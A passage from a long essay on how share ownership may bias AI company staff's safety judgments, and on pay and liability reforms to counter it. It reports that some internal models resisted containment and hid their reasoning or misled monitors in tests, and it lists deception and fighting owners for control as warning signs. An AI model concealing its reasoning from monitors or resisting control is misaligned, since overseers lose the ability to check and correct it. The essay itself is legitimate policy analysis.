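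Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so Thomas never having thought about the money was poor evidence that it had no effect. Thomas agreed that outsiders had good reason to be skeptical but didn't change position. A further comment was that the problem might be especially bad in AI. Nobody can measure the risk well, so it will rarely be obvious in a particular case that human survival is at stake, and even honorable people tend to rationalize when the facts are ambiguous.

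An unnoticed bias would matter even for staff who would never knowingly trade safety for money. Suppose an employee is determined to oppose any launch with more than a 1% chance of disaster, but unconsciously halves every risk estimate. They will support launches with a true risk of up to 2% while believing they have kept to their rule.

### Experiments on self-serving judgment

The best-known experiments on this kind of bias use a lawsuit. Two participants read the same file about a collision between a car and a motorcycle, then one plays the plaintiff, who is suing for $100,000, and the other plays the defendant. Before negotiating, each guesses how much a judge who had read the same file awarded, and earns a reward for a good guess. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews several studies of this case. Plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high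 as defendants', and pairs with very different guesses were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

The bias seems to arise while people are reading. In one version of the experiment, some participants learned which side they were on only after reading the file. Of those pairs, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew their sides from the start. AI lab staff who own shares are like the second group, because they know what they stand to gain before they see a model's test results.

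Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried to remove the bias. They gave the case to 98 business students, whose results counted toward a course grade. In the ordinary version, plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $21,800 more than defendants did. Although each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes of delay, 35% of pairs failed to settle within half an hour. In the other version, students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap in expected awards fell to about $4,700, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle.

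In earlier research, telling people about the bias had not reduced it. According to Babcock and colleagues, people who had been told expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. This strongly supports the reply to Thomas. We would expect employees to say their shares don't affect them whether or not it was true. Carlsmith's awareness of the conflict may not protect him much either, though writing out the best case against a launch might.

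Thomas's claim that other influences are stronger than money has better support. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting problems. Those told to imagine that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

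In the next experiment, 112 people played the buyer of a company, the seller, or an adviser to one of them. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million, so they had a reason to be objective. Sellers' advisers still put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

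Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the advisers. Some received a flat $9, some were paid according to the price their client got, and some depended on the client for a bonus. The payment method made no significant difference to the advisers' private estimates. Advisers with nothing to gain from a high or low price still favored their client's side, and they underestimated by how much. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

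Holding $10 million of shares could still affect judgment, since the advisers paid by results earned only 50 cents for each $1 million on the price. The experiment also had only 56 advisers, divided among six combinations of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. The findings only partly support Thomas's emphasis on friends and colleagues. In a third experiment, advisers who had got to know their clients were not significantly more biased than those who never met them, so having a side seems to have been enough to bias them.

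Taking a side even temporarily can have this effect. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, analyzed a class exercise in which 391 law students argued a Supreme Court case or judged the argument. The instructor assigned roles essentially at random, and most students had their role for 40 minutes or less. More than half of those who argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who argued against it. Reminding students to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect.

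Employees paid entirely in cash would still be biased toward their company because they work for it. Taking away their shares would remove one source of bias, though perhaps not the largest. However, working for one side can also make people more cautious. An evaluator whose job is to find dangers may see more of them, much as the auditors working for an investor approved fewer accounts.

Years of working for a company may affect people more than an hour in a laboratory. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest can compromise professionals who don't realize it. No one has run a comparable experiment on AI lab staff, so the best available evidence is what they have done when their shares were at stake.

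### The staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its independent directors owned no equity. Staff did, and they were about to sell some of it in a tender offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The day after the firing, Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in doubt.

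Within days, at least 725 of about 770 employees had threatened to quit unless the board resigned and brought Altman back, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Many said they might follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Thrive was still preparing the tender offer, assuming it could lure Altman back to OpenAI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

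The board gave way after five days. Heeter and Clark then reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale would go ahead and that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, or possibly more. If employees had sold all of that $1 billion, they would have averaged about $1.3 million each. The real average was probably lower because other shareholders could sell too.

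Money gave staff a reason to want Altman back. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarizes Business Insider interviews in which current and former employees said that few people wanted to work at Microsoft, because they disliked its bureaucracy and feared losing money. On this account, the threat to resign was mostly a way to put pressure on the board, since the signatories stood to lose a lot by carrying it out but very little if it worked.

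Other explanations also fit the revolt. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the board never gave them a detailed reason for firing him. In their letter, quoted in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, employees accused the directors of undermining OpenAI's mission and lacking the competence to oversee the company. Once most people had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out. The 94% who signed presumably included recent hires with little or no equity to sell. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to fire Altman, also signed, apparently because he feared the company would fall apart.

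OpenAI staff could have earned a good living elsewhere. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of anyone who left. But a new employer's salary would not have replaced a stake in a company whose value was rising quickly.

The revolt is weak evidence of how shareholding staff would respond to a real danger, because the board didn't claim that OpenAI was about to do anything dangerous. It is better evidence of the staff's power, since they forced out most of the board in less than a week. In their letter, they complained that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. A board meant to put safety ahead of profit would need to be willing to do that in an emergency. If directors ever tried to stop a launch that employees considered safe, the employees' shares would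 give them one more reason to revolt.

### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, AI company staff publicly called for tools that can slow automated model development, even though such tools could lower the value of their shares. All 1,134 people who signed their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on its first day worked for companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the count passed 1,200 the next day. It soon reached 1,324.

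If owning shares reliably kept people from acknowledging danger, hardly any of these employees would have signed the letter. But the letter asked for much less than a slowdown. It requested government support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Governments could build such tools and never use them. Even if they did, shareholders can gain from a slowdown that binds every company, so an employee could sign and still want the shares to do well.

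Signing also carried little risk at work. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, so an employee at Anthropic or OpenAI who signed was publicly agreeing with one of the company's leaders. At some companies, a worried employee may have found it easier to sign than to explain why they hadn't.

Fear is a simpler explanation than money for many of the signatures. The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident had rattled even Altman, who said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. Staff who took the incident as seriously as he did had a reason to sign, whether their wealth was in company shares or government bonds.

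Most employees didn't sign. Even if all 1,324 signatories had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, they would have been about 14% of the two companies' roughly 9,300 employees, and many worked elsewhere. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their shares or never got around to it. A letter asking each signatory's own employer to stop, whatever its rivals did, would have been a much better test of whether staff would give up money for safety.

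### Doubts about unreleased models

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety in September 2026, giving up Anthropic equity that would have started to vest two months later. He still held equity in OpenAI, a previous employer (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

Many who stayed are also worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. According to the sources, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted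 the companies to stop training new models entirely.

The report appeared five days after Anthropic's listing, when its employees had more money at stake than ever. They evidently still saw dangers in their company's products, which is some evidence against the idea that equity blinds people to risk. But it doesn't show that their shares had no effect, since they might have rated the danger even higher if they had been paid in cash.

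The sources also spoke anonymously, so they didn't have to risk their jobs. A damaging story could have lowered the price of shares they owned, but each could reasonably assume that their own comments would have little effect on the price. Anthropic's shares did fall that day, though reporters gave other explanations or none. Journalists tend to hear from worried people, and Mills doesn't say how many sources were employees or how much equity they held.

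Some employees favored keeping the best models inside the company. This would not necessarily hurt shareholders, because a company could use such a model for its own research and sell the results, or offer customers limited products based on it. Stopping training, which some employees wanted, would be much more expensive. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

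Some of the researchers and other staff told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. Executives often hold larger stakes than their employees, so these accounts fit the view that equity distorts judgment. But executives also spend more time with investors and customers and less time watching models misbehave in tests, and they are the ones who would have to explain a canceled launch. Those pressures would remain if the company paid them only in cash. Employees may also find it easier to see a conflict of interest in their bosses than in themselves, just as the students in the lawsuit experiments expected only their opponents to be biased.

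## Pay and liability rules that would change the incentive

Companies could pay staff differently, and lawmakers could change what shareholders owe after a disaster. In the launch example, the employee's 9.1% threshold comes from a possible gain of $1 million and a possible loss of $10 million. A rule would have to reduce the gain or increase the loss to lower that threshold.

### Cash pay for risk evaluators

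Paying risk evaluators in cash, as Scholl proposed, would leave them with nothing to gain from a launch. They would still lose their salary if the company collapsed, so any q above zero would give them a small financial reason for caution.

Paying evaluators in cash instead of stock would not cost much. OpenAI's average employee received $1.5 million in stock in 2025. If the company had 100 evaluators (an invented number) and paid each of them that amount in cash, it would need $150 million a year, or 2.5% of what it spent on stock pay.

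Owning shares makes an evaluator's warning more credible, as some of Scholl's readers pointed out. A purely selfish evaluator with $10 million of shares would warn only if they thought q was above 9.1%, so colleagues would have good reason to listen. But the same evaluator would keep quiet about a risk of 2% or 5%, which may be far too high for everyone outside the company. Evaluators also have to tell colleagues when a model is safe, and that message is more believable from someone who doesn't profit from the launch.

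Separate pay would also make it harder for people to move between research and evaluation. It could make evaluators look like a rival faction, and colleagues may be less willing to accept a costly decision from people they see as outsiders. A company can reduce this second problem by deciding in advance what it will do at each level of risk, so that its response depends less on who gives the warning. Such rules are hard to write for dangers nobody has seen before.

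Banks' experience suggests that evaluators also need authority. *Getting Incentives Right* (Bhagat, Bolton and Romano, 2014) reports that many banks paid their risk officers low or flat salaries before 2008, and that the officers' power to stop risky business varied widely. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, including whether the chief risk officer was a top executive. Banks with higher scores before the crisis were less exposed to extreme losses during it. An AI company that paid its evaluators in cash but let executives ignore them would probably gain little, especially since the executives would still own shares.

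### Shares that staff must keep

An employee who can sell half their shares after a launch, to buyers who ignore the risk, has a threshold of 18% instead of 9.1%. Sanjai Bhagat and Roberta Romano proposed a way to close this gap at banks. Executives would receive all their incentive pay in shares and options that they couldn't sell or exercise until two to four years after leaving. The rule would also cover anyone else whose decisions could seriously harm the bank, such as traders. They could still sell 10% to 15% of their awards each year, plus enough to pay any extra tax.

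Bhagat and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary trading strategy. Each year it has a five in six chance of earning $500 million and a one in six chance of a loss, which starts at $500 million and grows over time. Investors don't know that the loss grows, so they value 12 years of the strategy at $2.27 billion. The executives do know, and can calculate that the strategy is worth minus $152 million. Executives who can sell their shares after a few good years may still profit, while those who have to keep them probably won't.

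If the rule limited an employee's sales before a disaster to 15% of their stake, the threshold in the launch example would be 10.7%. No holding rule can push a risk-neutral employee's threshold below 9.1%, because it only keeps them in the position of an ordinary shareholder. It restrains a risk-averse employee more, because most of their wealth is in one company and they can't diversify. Bhagat and colleagues worry about this extra caution and suggest granting a higher proportion of options to offset it. At an AI company, the extra caution is one of the rule's best effects, and granting more options would weaken it.

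Staff would want more shares to compensate for the risk and the wait. But long waits are workable, since partners in private equity funds commonly wait seven to ten years for most of their pay.

A more serious problem is that people could start the waiting period by resigning. Bebchuk (2012), in *Testimony of Professor Lucian A. Bebchuk*, pointed out that such rules give executives a reason to leave, especially successful, long-serving executives with the most valuable shares. He preferred fixed dates. For example, an executive could sell nothing for two years after shares vest and then another 20% each year, with a further limit on how much of their total holding they could sell in any one year. In the launch example, an employee whose shares had just vested would have a threshold of 9.1% for a disaster in the first two years and 15% for a disaster after they had sold 40%.

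A holding period that continues after someone leaves could also discourage public warnings. A researcher who resigned over safety would still own shares, and their price might fall if people believed the researcher's warnings. Fixed dates don't solve this problem, but a holding-period exemption for staff who report serious dangers might.

Any holding rule also needs a ban on hedging. Otherwise, an employee could buy put options, which give the right to sell shares at a fixed price. With puts on all their shares at today's price, they would lose nothing in a disaster and would favor the launch at any q below 1. Because executives could also bet against an index of their whole industry, Bhagat and colleagues would require board approval for such trades.

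These rules may need to cover staff below the top executives. Bhagat and colleagues describe a study of 77 banks by Viral Acharya and others, which found that banks took more risk when the pay of these staff depended more on short-term results. Those risks led to large losses in the crisis. Short-term pay could similarly encourage risk-taking by AI researchers and engineers who influence launches.

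### Deferred bonuses and clawbacks

In 2009 the G20 countries agreed on milder standards for banks. Banks would pay a substantial part of senior staff's bonuses, such as more than half, in shares. They would also hold back 40% to 60% of bonuses for at least three years, so that they could reduce the unpaid part if the profits turned out to be illusory. A clawback goes further and makes people return money they have already received.

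American clawback laws mostly apply when a company has to correct its accounts. Since 2023, stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' excess bonuses after such a correction, so Anthropic now needs a clawback policy. But the requirement covers only pay that depends on financial results, not shares that vest with time, and an AI disaster needn't involve false accounts. Bhagat and colleagues make the same criticism of clawbacks at banks, where the huge losses of 2008 came without corrections to earlier accounts.

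A company could instead adopt a clawback that applies after a serious safety failure. Its effect would depend on how much the company took back. Suppose the employee sells half their shares for $5.5 million after the launch. If they had to return only the $500,000 profit on those shares after a disaster, the threshold would fall from 18% to 17%. If they had to return the whole $5.5 million, it would be 9.1% again.

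Getting bonuses back may require suing each person who received one. To avoid this, Bebchuk prefers keeping bonuses in a company account for several years and reducing them if later results no longer justify them, even if the original financial statements were accurate.

The threat of losing pay can also lead people to take more risks once things are going badly. Bhagat and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which participants facing a loss chose the riskier of two projects more often if they were subject to a clawback. An AI executive who discovered a dangerous flaw might similarly gamble on fixing it quietly.

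Who controls the clawback also matters. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticize it. OpenAI said it had never used this power, and it dropped the terms after they became public. An AI company's clawback should therefore depend on an independent finding of a safety failure, not on management's judgment of who has harmed the company.

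### Pay that resembles debt

Holding periods and clawbacks make staff behave more like long-term shareholders. Bebchuk and Spamann argue in *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (2010) that such rules can't solve the whole problem, because shareholders themselves may gain from risks that are bad for society. A bank executive who owns shares benefits from the bank's gains but bears none of the losses that fall on lenders, depositors and taxpayers. The owners of an AI company are in a similar position when q is between 0.9% and 9.1%, because they gain on average from a launch that could do $10 trillion of uncompensated harm.

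One remedy is to make the company owe its executives money. Economists call this inside debt, and it most commonly takes the form of company pensions and salary that an executive agrees to receive later. The executive gets no more than the agreed sum if the company succeeds, and has to wait for repayment alongside its other unsecured lenders if it fails.

Edmans and Liu (2011) show in *Inside Debt* why paying executives in company debt may work better than a bonus for avoiding bankruptcy. Executives lose the bonus if the company fails, however bad the failure is. The value of debt depends on both whether the company fails and how much money is left if it does, so an executive who holds it has a reason to limit the damage.

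The table applies the idea to the launch example. It assumes that the debt, like the shares, becomes worthless in a company-ending disaster.

| Shares | Company debt | Gain from success | Loss in disaster | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | none | $1 million | $10 million | 9.1% |
| $5 million | $5 million | $500,000 | $10 million | 4.8% |
| $2 million | $8 million | $200,000 | $10 million | 2.0% |
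| $0.9 million | $9.1 million | $90,000 | $10 million | 0.9% |
| none | $10 million | none | $10 million | 0% |

If the employee held about $900,000 in shares and $9.1 million in debt, they would be as cautious about the launch as someone who counted the full $10 trillion of harm to outsiders, without ever having to pay those outsiders anything. The other pay rules cannot do this as cheaply.

Bebchuk suggested tying bankers' pay to a fixed percentage of all their bank's shares and bonds together. That would make a big difference at a bank, which borrows most of its money. If the $1 trillion company in the launch example owed $20 billion, pay tied this way would be only 2% debt and would lower the threshold from 9.1% to 8.9%. To lower it substantially, an AI company would have to pay its staff with a much higher ratio of debt to shares than the company's own.

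Inside debt also does little to discourage employees from risking a disaster that the company could survive. If the shares fell by 30% but the company could still pay its debts, an employee with half their holdings in shares and half in inside debt would lose $1.5 million, compared with a possible gain of $500,000. The employee would expect to lose money only if the chance of disaster exceeded 25%, the same threshold as for someone who held only shares.

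The best evidence comes from banks. *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (van Bekkum, 2016) examined 319 American banks whose chief executive or chief financial officer held inside debt at the end of 2006. Banks where these officers held more inside debt relative to their shares lost less of their market value between July 2007 and March 2009 and were less prone to extreme losses. They also had fewer bad property loans and relied less on short-term borrowing. Their share prices had risen less before the crisis, so the caution had reduced shareholders' earlier gains.

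Cautious banks may prefer to offer generous pensions, and cautious people may prefer to work for them. Van Bekkum used statistical methods to address this and still found the effect, though the sample was fairly small. The terms of the debt probably matter too, because executives who can choose how the company invests their deferred pay could move it into assets that would survive the company's collapse.

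Staff who hold mostly debt also have less reason to make the company succeed, which is why Edmans and Liu find that executives should usually hold proportionally more equity than debt. Someone who held only debt would oppose every launch with any risk of ruin, even one with enormous benefits for the public. Bhagat and colleagues add that company debt is often hard to value because it rarely trades. They would rather make banks borrow less, but that would hardly help at an AI company with little debt.

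AIG, the insurer that the US government rescued in 2008, has tied executives' pay to the value of its debt, as Edmans and Liu (2010) note in a summary of their paper. Bebchuk wanted regulators to control the structure of bankers' pay but leave pay at other companies alone, because taxpayers guarantee bank deposits. AI companies take no deposits, but his argument may also apply to them because outsiders would suffer much of the harm from an AI disaster.

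### Windfall equity

Another suggestion, "windfall equity", would pay staff only if AI turned out to be safe and massively improved the world. It is only a sketch so far, and its effects could vary widely with the terms.

A large payment for an unlikely success is much like an option, even if the success would be good for everyone. Suppose an employee will receive $100 million if AI greatly benefits the world, and the chance of this is 10%. If a launch would raise the chance to 11% unless it caused a disaster, the employee would accept a risk of disaster of up to 9.1%, the same as a shareholder would. If the launch would raise the chance to 20%, the employee would accept a risk of up to 50%.

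A safer version would pay a fixed sum after, say, 20 years, provided that no AI company had caused a catastrophe. A launch could only reduce the chance of payment, so the financial threshold would be zero. Staff would receive the same amount whichever company led the industry, so the payment would give them no reason to want their own company to win a race. But 20 years is a long time to wait, and someone would have to decide what counted as a catastrophe. Each company would also be paying its staff partly for its rivals' good behavior, and would be reluctant to do so unless all the companies contributed to a common fund.

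### Unlimited liability for shareholders

Instead of changing pay, lawmakers could make shareholders cover harm the company can't pay for. Hansmann and Kraakman proposed this in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). Each shareholder would owe unpaid damages in proportion to the shares they owned. If a hotel fire left $200 million unpaid, for example, an investor with 5% of the hotel company would owe $10 million. Ordinary lenders, who can assess the company before dealing with it, would still have no claim on shareholders.

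In the launch example, the employee would owe $100 million of the $10 trillion. If they could pay, their threshold would fall to 0.9%. But personal bankruptcy limits what a court can collect. The threshold would be 7.7% for an employee with $2 million outside the company and 2.0% for one with $40 million. Even a founder with $20 billion of shares and $280 million in cash would have a threshold of 9.0%, because nearly everything they could lose is already in the shares.

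The rule would affect staff mainly through the share price, and only if investors have a good idea of the risk. Suppose q is 1%, and outside investors know this and have enough money to pay. The launch would make the company worth $11 billion less to its owners on average, counting their possible liability. The employee's stake would fall by about $110,000, even if the employee had no savings for a court to take.

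Under Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal, employees could still escape liability by selling their shares after a launch but before anyone discovered a flaw. The proposal would hold liable whoever owned shares when victims filed their claims or, if earlier, when managers learned that claims were very likely. If the company dissolved first without a successor, its last shareholders would be liable.

Hansmann and Kraakman argue that courts could collect from thousands of shareholders, though many people doubt it. They point out that bankruptcy trustees already collect debts from thousands of people, and that large institutions own much of the stock market. California made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings from 1849 to 1931 without crippling its economy. Most states also made bank shareholders liable for more than their investment until the 1930s. However, lawsuits big enough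 to bankrupt a large company were rare then.

Hansmann and Kraakman assumed that damages would rarely be more than five times a company's value. Someone with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would then lose at most $25,000. If damages were ten times the company's value, as in the launch example, they would owe $50,000 and lose their shares. Investors could limit this risk by holding less of each company, but employees who receive most of their pay in shares can't. Those employees would probably demand cash instead, and would then have less reason to favor risky launches.

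LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, argues that the 1991 proposal would need thousands of lawsuits and that investors could avoid it by moving to countries that refused to enforce it. He would instead hold liable whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, even if they later sold their shares. At Anthropic, this might cover the founders but not ordinary staff. It would give the founders little extra reason for caution today, but more as they moved money out of the company.

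### Compulsory insurance

A law could also require AI companies to insure against harm to outsiders. If insurers charged more for riskier launches, owners would have to pay for the danger in advance, while the company still had money.

The effect on the launch example depends on the amount of cover. The online essay *Foom Liability* suggests requiring the most ambitious labs to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. If the insurer knew q and charged exactly the expected cost, $10 billion of cover would lower the owners' threshold from 9.1% to 9.0%, and $100 billion would lower it to 8.4%. Cover of $1 trillion would lower it to 4.9%, and $10 trillion to 0.9%, but no insurer could sell that much. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that the damage from a disaster that killed a million people would exceed what any plausible policy would cover.

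The premium has to reflect the risk. If the insurer estimated q at half its true value, $1 trillion of cover would lower the threshold only to 6.4%. If the premium didn't depend on the launch at all, the threshold would stay at 9.1%.

Insurance can also make companies less careful. Suppose a contained disaster would lower the share price by 30%, and half of that fall reflects damages. If the insurer pays the damages and doesn't charge for the added risk, the shares fall by only 15%, and the threshold rises from 25% to 40%. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can fund safety research, inspect companies, charge careless ones more, leave them to bear part of each loss, or refuse to insure them. But insurers that compete hard for customers may charge too little and inspect too little.

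Trout therefore favors a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes. A single specialized insurer would serve the few leading developers, and they would ideally own it together. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, since they would all pay for one company's disaster. Trout would forbid a company from simply insuring itself through its own subsidiary. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance.)

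An insurer that can refuse cover could stop a launch, which may matter more than the premiums it charges. But it would need to understand the models about as well as their developers do. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that regulators could set the right amount of cover for each company and keep it up to date. They would use insurance requirements to support unlimited liability, not replace it. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report from the Institute for Law & AI, combines compulsory insurance for some uses of AI with larger punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

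### Extinction and near misses

No payment rule can punish anyone for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect or pay. An insurer that priced policies only by expected claims would charge nothing for this risk, since it would never have to pay out.

Rules that reduce the reward for a risky launch can still help. At γ = 2, replacing half the employee's shares with company debt would lower the extinction risk they accept from 0.13% to about 0.07%, just as selling half the shares would.

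The other approach is to charge companies for smaller accidents that resemble the beginning of a takeover by AI. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in *Foom Liability*, which prompted the essay of the same name about insurance. "Foom" refers to an AI system improving itself so fast that its owners lose control. Hanson expects many near misses for every such disaster, for example an AI that tries to hide its plans but fails. A company would owe damages of

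D = (M + H) × F^N,

where H is the harm to victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm, out of eight:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
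- it fought its owners for control
- it stole other people's property

The company would owe this amount no matter how careful it had been, and would have to show in advance that it could pay. Unlike Weil's proposal for punitive damages, the formula doesn't require a court to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will probably kill everyone, said he could see the rule helping if countries enforced it worldwide.

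The result depends heavily on the numbers lawmakers choose. Suppose a court found four of the eight signs and very little direct harm in an incident like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. If M were $1 billion and F were 2, the company would owe $16 billion. If F were 3, it would owe $81 billion. The employee in the launch example would lose $160,000 in the first case and $810,000 in the second.

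### What AI companies do now

No frontier AI company appears to have adopted any of these designs in full. Anthropic restricts when staff can sell, but its limits end about a year after the listing, far sooner than they would under Bhagat and Romano's plan. Carlsmith's account of joining Anthropic shows that the company offers equity even to people who work on shaping Claude's character.

Microsoft, which also develops AI models, said in 2024 that it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in cybersecurity. This links pay to safety, but it covers only one kind of danger. Bhagat and colleagues are wary of performance targets in general, because managers may meet them in ways that do damage elsewhere. An AI company that paid executives for passing safety tests would give them a reason to prefer easy tests.

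Anthropic's embedded outside evaluators come closest to Scholl's proposal, provided they don't own Anthropic shares. They can study a model without profiting from its launch, but the executives who decide whether to release it can still profit.
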